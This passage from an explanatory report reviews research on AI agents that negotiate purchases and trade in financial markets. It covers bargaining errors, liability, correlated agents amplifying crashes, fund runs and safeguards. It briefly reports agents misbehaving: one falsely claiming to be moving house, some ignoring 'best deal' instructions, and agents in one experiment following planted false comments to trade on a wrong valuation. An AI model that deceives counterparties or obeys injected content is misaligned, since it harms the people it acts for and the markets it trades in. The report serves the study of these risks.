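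Some of the agents' errors had nothing to do with price. One bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. Another claimed to be busy moving into a new home while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog. Participants still liked the service, and 46% said they would pay for something similar. But the participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents. They were trading with colleagues and had little reason to exploit one another.

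### Simulated shops and customers

Finding the right seller is harder in a larger market. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where customers' agents search for businesses such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for an order. A customer might want a restaurant that serves both agua fresca and empanadas and has free parking. The customer's agent has to find out which restaurants qualify, because their listings may not include these details.

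The best models came close to the highest possible welfare, but only when the search tool worked ideally. Results got much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave a fast response a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer.

If three restaurants qualify, the worst one will usually get the order if it answers first. Restaurants then have more reason to answer quickly than to improve their food or lower their prices. Speed helps when the other side accepts at once, but in Peng and colleagues' auctions, fast agents on one side lost money because they kept improving their offers while people waited.

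Agents can also misunderstand a budget. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulates consumer purchases in which both sides use agents. *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, an account of the results by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that agents with a high budget often accepted an offer as soon as it fell within budget, despite instructions to get the best deal. They paid about 10% more than agents with a low budget for the same products. Other buyers' agents, mostly weaker models with low budgets, kept demanding discounts after the seller had named its lowest price, and the negotiation stalled.

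Giving the agent a lower limit is an imperfect solution. If Amir names $19,000 instead of $22,000, his agent can't overpay by much, but it will also reject a car at $19,500, which would have saved him $2,500. The lower limit works as a commitment and carries the same risk of losing the sale.

### Who pays for a bad deal

Whether anyone besides the agent's owner loses depends on the kind of mistake. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), on firms whose agents bargain with suppliers, compares agents with a theoretical equilibrium to tell whether they create value, transfer it to the other side or destroy it. Ruth and Amir's car shows the difference, taking $20,000 as the price that equally good negotiators would reach:

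| Mistake by Amir's agent | Amir's loss | Ruth's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $21,000 | $1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Fails to agree | $2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Pays $22,500 | $2,500 | +$2,500 |

In the last row, Amir would have done better to go to the dealer, so his agent should not have accepted. If a firm lets an agent negotiate with hundreds of small suppliers, the agent could repeat this kind of error in every contract.

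In the experiments, people who delegated to an agent bore any losses themselves. Sellers who delegated in Normann and colleagues' market kept whatever the algorithm earned, and Anthropic's employees paid for their agents' purchases out of their $100. For agents used outside the laboratory, Legal IT Insider asks whether responsibility lies with the organisation that deploys the agent, the company that provides the model or the person who wrote the prompt. Anthropic says legal frameworks for such agents don't exist yet.

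*AI Agents are not ready* explains that when a person appoints a human agent, the person keeps a right of control, and the law gives the agent duties and divides liability between the two of them and third parties. These rules are hard to apply to a language model because several parties influence what it does. The user writes the prompt, the provider trains the model, and a platform and various tools may introduce other aims. For example, a shopping platform that earns a commission on every sale might prefer that its agent accept offers quickly.

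The user chose the agent and could have given it better instructions, which is a reason to leave the loss with the user, but only if users can tell a good agent from a bad one. The people represented by Haiku apparently couldn't. The provider is better placed to find out, since it can run its model through thousands of negotiations with known values and measure how much the model concedes.

However, a rule that made the provider pay for every weak bargain would be hard to enforce. To show that his agent lost him $1,000, Amir would have to prove that Ruth would have accepted $20,000. Researchers know each seller's minimum price in a trading game, but Amir doesn't know Ruth's. Ruth has also done nothing wrong, so there is no obvious reason to take the money back from her. A claim is easier to prove when the agent has broken a clear instruction. If Amir set a limit of $22,000 and his agent paid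 $22,500, the prompt and the receipt are enough to prove the mistake.

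## Correlated agents and market stability

When an agent makes a bad trade, its owner usually bears the loss. If agents acting for millions of people all make the same trade at once, they can move the price for everyone.

On 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that agents that respond alike to similar prompts "could amplify volatility in stress" (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, 2026). In November, Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said that trading agents could also collude and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's assessment that month looked at agents that respond to similar information or interact across institutions (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous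 financial AI*, 2026).

The argument behind these warnings has five premises:

1. Many investors let AI agents trade for them.
2. The agents reach similar decisions.
3. Their similar orders move prices.
4. The price moves trigger further similar orders.
5. People are too slow to stop this, or no longer involved.

Without the fourth premise, similar orders would cause a single jump in the price, not a crash that feeds on itself.

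### How many investors delegate

The first premise is still mostly a forecast. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions. Neither figure shows that an agent placed the orders. Breeden said that investors mainly use AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though the use of autonomous agents could rise quickly (华尔街见闻's *英国央行官员称AI模型犹如会说谎的青少年，智能体兴起或引发市场崩盘*). Traders told the trade publication Risk.net in November 2026 that agentic trading was still far off.

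Higher figures usually measure something else. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites a report that about 91% of hedge funds use AI tools or plan to. That figure would include a fund whose analysts only use a chatbot to summarise company reports.

### Why more agents don't cancel out each other's errors

Suppose 1,000 agents each decide how many shares to buy, and each is typically wrong by 100 shares. If their errors are independent, those that buy too many mostly cancel out those that buy too few. If the agents tend to make the same error, adding more of them does much less to reduce the average error.

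Let s² be the variance of one agent's decision, r the correlation between any two agents' decisions, and n the number of agents. The variance of their total is n × s² for the agents individually, plus r × s² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The second term in the brackets shrinks as agents join, but the first doesn't, so the variance can never fall below r × s².

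| Agents | Correlation r | Variance of the average | Typical error of the average | Typical error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.001 × s² | 3.2 shares | 3,200 shares |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.55 × s² | 74.2 shares | 742 shares |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5005 × s² | 70.7 shares | 70,700 shares |

When agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from 10 agents to 1,000 barely reduces the error in their average estimate. The average of 1,000 such agents is as unreliable as the average of two independent ones, and its error is 22 times what it would be if all 1,000 were independent.

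*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) measures the same effect in dollars. A single agent requires $2,245 of capital to cover its possible losses. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, the requirement falls to $153 per agent, but it falls only to $782 if they all share a base model.

### How alike the models are

A correlation of 0.5 is close to the best available estimate. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 invented situations. They first removed the part of each answer that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its value, because traders who close that gap make prices more accurate. The remaining parts were still correlated, so averaging any number of models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, about half of the 0.021 for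 a single model.

Pairs of more capable models agreed more, and it made no clear difference whether the same company had developed both. This result comes from 21 pairs of only seven models, so it is less certain than its p-value of 0.001 suggests. The cause could also be fairly harmless, because all the models saw the same price trends and analysts' opinions, and a weak model that interprets these erratically will agree less with every other model.

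Agreement among agents is also useful when they are right. Ross and colleagues ran a simulated market in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The larger the copies' share of the market, the closer the price stayed to the asset's value.

The researchers then gave every agent the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the agents' estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30% too high. In markets with only language models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments that share fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

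The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tests obedience, which Lopez-Lira had already found to be strong. A real rumour would usually have to compete with other news. The experiment is still a good reason to look for errors that agents share, because a high correlation alone isn't enough to tell whether the agents will steady the price or distort it.

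### Two investors in a million

Kohli used the estimate from Ross and colleagues in a simulation of automated wealth management, in which agents advise clients and trade for them. The correlation between two clients' agents depends on three numbers:

- h is the share of an agent's view that is specific to its client, assumed to be 0.4.
- c is the share of the rest that is common to all models, 0.48.
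- H is the chance that two clients' agents use the same provider. It is 0.66 if providers' shares match those of consumer chatbots in September 2026, when one company had 80.5% of usage.

The correlation is then (1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H) = 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49. Even with millions of clients, their views vary only as much as those of about two independent investors. If the clients were spread evenly over a very large number of providers, H would approach zero, but the equivalent number of independent investors would rise only to 3.5. Kohli calls this limit the monoculture floor.

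In Kohli's simulations, market-wide falls were about as large when every agent used the same model as when their views were independent. The agents mostly had views about which shares to prefer, so they sold one share to buy another.

Those falls came mainly from the agents' risk rules. Half of the agents sold shares when recent prices had been too volatile for their client, and 30% halved the client's holdings after their value fell more than 15% from its peak. Each rule protects the individual client, but the agents all measure volatility in the same market, so many of them sell on the same day.

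Kohli calibrated the simulation with the daily returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022. Orders moved prices by the square root of the outstanding imbalance, a common estimate of how real markets react. When the agents managed 1% of the market, they lowered prices by more than 0.62% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The figure was 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with a traditional automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client only once a month.

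Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market:

| Crisis | Fall without agents | Change in the fall with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.3% | +2.5 points |
| 2008 | 67.8% | −1.5 points |
| 2011 | 18.8% | +1.8 points |
| 2020 | 39.7% | +8.6 points |
| 2022 | 17.8% | −0.2 points |

The agents did the most damage in the fast crash of 2020. In the long decline of 2008, they sold early, then started buying again before the market reached its lowest point.

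These figures depend on how other investors behave, and the simulation represents those investors only as a formula that gradually absorbs the agents' orders. Real bargain hunters might buy sooner and soften the fall, or traders who expected the forced sales might sell first and make it worse.

### How strong is the feedback?

The fourth premise can be written as a simple sum. Suppose that bad news lowers a price by 1%, and that each fall triggers sales that cause another fall q times as large. The total fall, in percent, is 1 + q + q² + …, which equals 1/(1 − q) if q is below 1. The price falls by 1.25% if q is 0.2, by 2% if it is 0.5 and by 20% if it is 0.95. If q is 1 or more, the fall has no limit in this formula.

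For forced selling, q rises with the share of the market that agents manage, the proportion of them that follow risk rules, the amount each rule makes them sell and how much those sales move prices. Kohli's simulations suggest that q is small. In a harsher version, in which every agent followed the rules and prices moved in proportion to orders, the estimated q reached only 0.06, which would make a shock 6% larger. With the square-root formula, the feedback also weakens as sales build up.

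In this model, agents do harm mostly by selling at the same time, and the further sales this triggers add little. Kohli's index for forecasting large falls was equally accurate with and without q.

Meng and Chen arrive at a higher figure, between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18 to 54% larger. A fall of 10% would become one of between 11.8 and 15.4%. Their feedback works differently, because in their model a wrong price can change what the asset is really worth. A company whose share price has fallen may have to pay more to borrow, for example, which reduces its profits. They calculate q as

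q = share of investors using AI × correlation of their information × effect of price on value ÷ price impact

If prices had no effect on value, q would be zero. Correlated agents would still make prices more volatile, but they wouldn't multiply shocks.

Meng and Chen estimate the first three terms at 0.70, 0.60 and 0.28, but on thin evidence. They infer the share using AI from the growing similarity of US fund managers' holdings. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the years to 2022. Nearly all of this rise happened before ChatGPT appeared, so language models can't be the cause. Other kinds of AI may have contributed, but so may the growth of index investing and of a few giant technology companies. Meng and Chen tested for such explanations and call their evidence of causation suggestive.

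The estimate of 0.28 comes from how long prices stay away from a measure of value based on analysts' forecasts. Meng and Chen acknowledge that prices could also be slow to return because investors need time to learn. The range of 18 to 54% is therefore better read as an illustration of the model than as a forecast.

### Runs on a fund

Investors can also set off a run by withdrawing money because they expect others to. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could either redeem their share for 1 or stay. The fund's assets are hard to sell, so it has to give up assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, and the investors who stay bear the cost. If W investors redeem, each of those who stay receives

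2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments. If θ is 0.6, staying pays:

| Investors who redeem | Payoff from staying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 1.00 |
| 29 | 0.79 |

An investor should redeem if they expect more than 20 others to redeem, and stay if they expect fewer. Both a full run and no run are therefore equilibria, as they are for any θ between 0.5 and about 0.77. Investors should always redeem below that range and always stay above it.

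Thirty Q-learning investors behaved almost identically, redeeming when θ was below about 0.56 and staying when it was higher. Thirty agents using the language model DeepSeek R1 also made the right choice outside the range, but within it some redeemed and some stayed, even though they had identical instructions and the researchers had set the model's randomness to the minimum. Their written reasoning differed mainly in what they expected the others to do.

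This counts against the second premise, since even copies of one model can disagree when a decision depends on guessing what others will do. The fund is still at risk when they disagree, because a partial run is costly and harder to predict.

The researchers then added the risk of default. The fund's investments now returned 2 with probability θ and otherwise nothing, which left the average return unchanged. DeepSeek agents calculated the average return and behaved as before. The Q-learning investors redeemed whenever θ was below roughly 0.85, although staying was the better choice above 0.77 whatever the others did.

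Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody redeems, so staying is worth 1.60 on average. Each default lowers an algorithm's estimate of that value by 10%. After five defaults in a row the estimate is 0.94, which is less than the guaranteed 1 from redeeming. The algorithm then redeems and the estimate stays too low, much as it did for large orders in Dou and colleagues' noisy markets. The bias raised speculators' profits in those markets, but here it makes every investor poorer, and each withdrawal also makes staying less profitable for the others.

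In another version, each investor received a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ. DeepSeek agents then all reasoned that the others would redeem below some cutoff, and their redemptions closely matched the theory. The differing estimates made the agents' behaviour more predictable by giving them a common way to work out what the others would do.

Anand and colleagues found that the type of AI affects how a run develops. They compared their agents with theory rather than with people, so their results don't show whether a fund with human investors would be safer.

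### Speculative attacks

Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, compares AI agents with people, using results from other researchers' laboratory experiments. In the game, traders decide whether to attack a market, for instance by selling a currency that a central bank is trying to support. An attack is profitable only if enough traders join it.

In an experiment by Kim and Palfrey, the participants all knew what a successful attack would pay, but they coordinated on one only 12% of the time. Yang's Q-learning traders could learn to coordinate on a crisis without any information about the payoff.

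When traders had private but inaccurate information about the payoff, people became very cautious and the algorithms attacked more often. This suggests the algorithms would add most to the danger in uncertain times. But they still attacked less readily than theory predicts for rational traders, and missed profits as a result.

When private information was more accurate, the algorithms attacked only for a higher payoff, whereas people attacked for a lower one. A regulator who improved such information might therefore make attacks less likely in a market of algorithms but more likely in a market of people. Announcing the information publicly also made the algorithms more cautious on average but less predictable, and they sometimes coordinated on news unrelated to the payoff.

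The same learning bias could explain why the two studies seem to disagree about whether Q-learning traders are too timid or too bold. After a streak of bad luck, these algorithms avoid the action with the uncertain payoff. This causes runs on funds, where the uncertain action is to stay invested, but prevents some currency crises, where the uncertain action is to attack. Yang's finding that algorithms attack more when they learn more slowly fits this explanation, because a slow learner gives less weight to each loss.

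The comparison with people is only approximate because the algorithms played until their behaviour settled, which takes far more rounds than anyone could play in a laboratory.

### Would people do better?

Markets crashed long before anyone used language models, and past sell-offs suggest that investors can act alike without agreeing to. Kohli recalls that in October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion in shares under "portfolio insurance", formulas that sold when prices fell. In August 2007, funds that had independently bought similar shares all sold them at once. Both episodes are evidence against the claim in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that correlated behaviour is a new risk because people act alike only on purpose, which competition and the law discourage.

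The effect on market stability depends on whether agents would be more alike than the investors they replace. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, language models herded less than financial professionals, but a group that relies on one model can make the same mistake without herding. Nobody has measured the correlation between people in the situations that Ross and colleagues used. If the correlation between human traders who read the same prices and analysts' opinions were also about 0.5, replacing them with agents would change little.

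Mixing models may not guarantee variety either. Ross and colleagues found that capable models from different companies still agreed, and Saxena and colleagues found that half of their markets with six different models produced a bubble.

An older experiment bears on the fifth premise. In *Human and Artificial Agents in a Crash-Prone Financial Market*, Feldman and Friedman (2010) put people into a market of programs that was prone to bubbles and crashes. The people earned less than the programs overall but more in the periods with the most crashes. Inexperienced people made small markets less stable but had little effect on larger ones. People can evidently cope with a crash among simple programs, but they may not be able to stop one.

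Meng and Chen add that people may lose the skill to intervene if they rely on AI for long enough. In their simulations, a market took about eight years to move from varied strategies to a monoculture, and more than 15 to move back after the pressure to conform ended. These times depend on an assumed rate of forgetting, which the researchers based on studies of other skills.

### What the safeguards achieve

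Kohli tested several safeguards with agents managing 5% of the market. The table shows how much each one changed the size of the worst market-wide falls the agents caused.

| Safeguard | Change in the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten model providers of equal size | No clear change |
| Large random variations in each agent's views | +12% |
| Spreading each order over five days | −24% |
| Limiting agents' trading when their combined orders are large | −35% |
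| Varying the risk rules between clients | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

Varying the rules works because clients no longer reach their limits on the same day. It helped most with rules that respond to volatility, while slower selling was more effective for rules that respond to losses. Together, the three measures had no measurable cost for clients, and the limit on trading took effect on only 0.7% of days, compared with 15% when Kohli used it alone.

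Meng and Chen are more optimistic about model diversity. In their calculations, reducing the correlation from 0.7 to 0.3 lowers the multiplier from 1.52 to 1.08, although capping correlation improved results only modestly in their simulations. One likely reason for the disagreement is that their market has a single asset, so any shared error affects the whole market. In Kohli's market with 20 shares, many errors only move money from one share to another.

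Diversity also helped in Kohli's simulations when one provider failed. False pessimistic information lowered the market by 1.05% when it reached the provider with 80% of clients, but by only 0.19% when it reached one of ten equal providers. Diversity made no difference if every provider received the same false information. It is hard to achieve because each firm would rather have the most capable model than an unusual one.

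Human oversight was the most effective single measure in Meng and Chen's simulations. Limiting investors' reliance on AI to 70% of a decision reduced volatility by 26%. But the simulated people are designed to make independent errors, so their judgements balance one another, whereas real people might all want to sell in a panic.

Meng and Chen also found that speed limits made markets less stable, because they drove away fast traders who had been willing to take the other side of trades, and slower traders couldn't replace them. Kohli's apparently contradictory result came from spreading orders over several days, which slows a different group, investors whose rules force them to sell.

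A circuit breaker halts trading for everyone after a large fall. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary for the European Central Bank, Anand and colleagues suggest such tools to curb runs, but their experiments didn't include one. Kohli's market had a circuit breaker that took effect after a 7% fall, but most of the damage occurred before prices had fallen that far. A pause helps only if someone uses it to reconsider, and a Q-learning investor that undervalues staying in a fund would still redeem when the market reopened.

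The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to study whether agents herd and whether circuit breakers or kill switches could contain the damage (信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*). None of the models described here tests a kill switch. Switching off the agents would end their forced selling, but it would also stop any that were buying. In Ross and colleagues' market, agents with accurate information brought the price back to the asset's value, so switching them off after a shock would have kept the price away from that value for longer.

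Before using the switch, a regulator would therefore need to know what the agents were doing. Kohli proposes that firms report only the total of their agents' orders, using encryption to hide individual clients' trades. In simulations, an index combining this total with market volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation across markets in later extreme falls. The concentration of model providers is much easier to observe but explained none of it.
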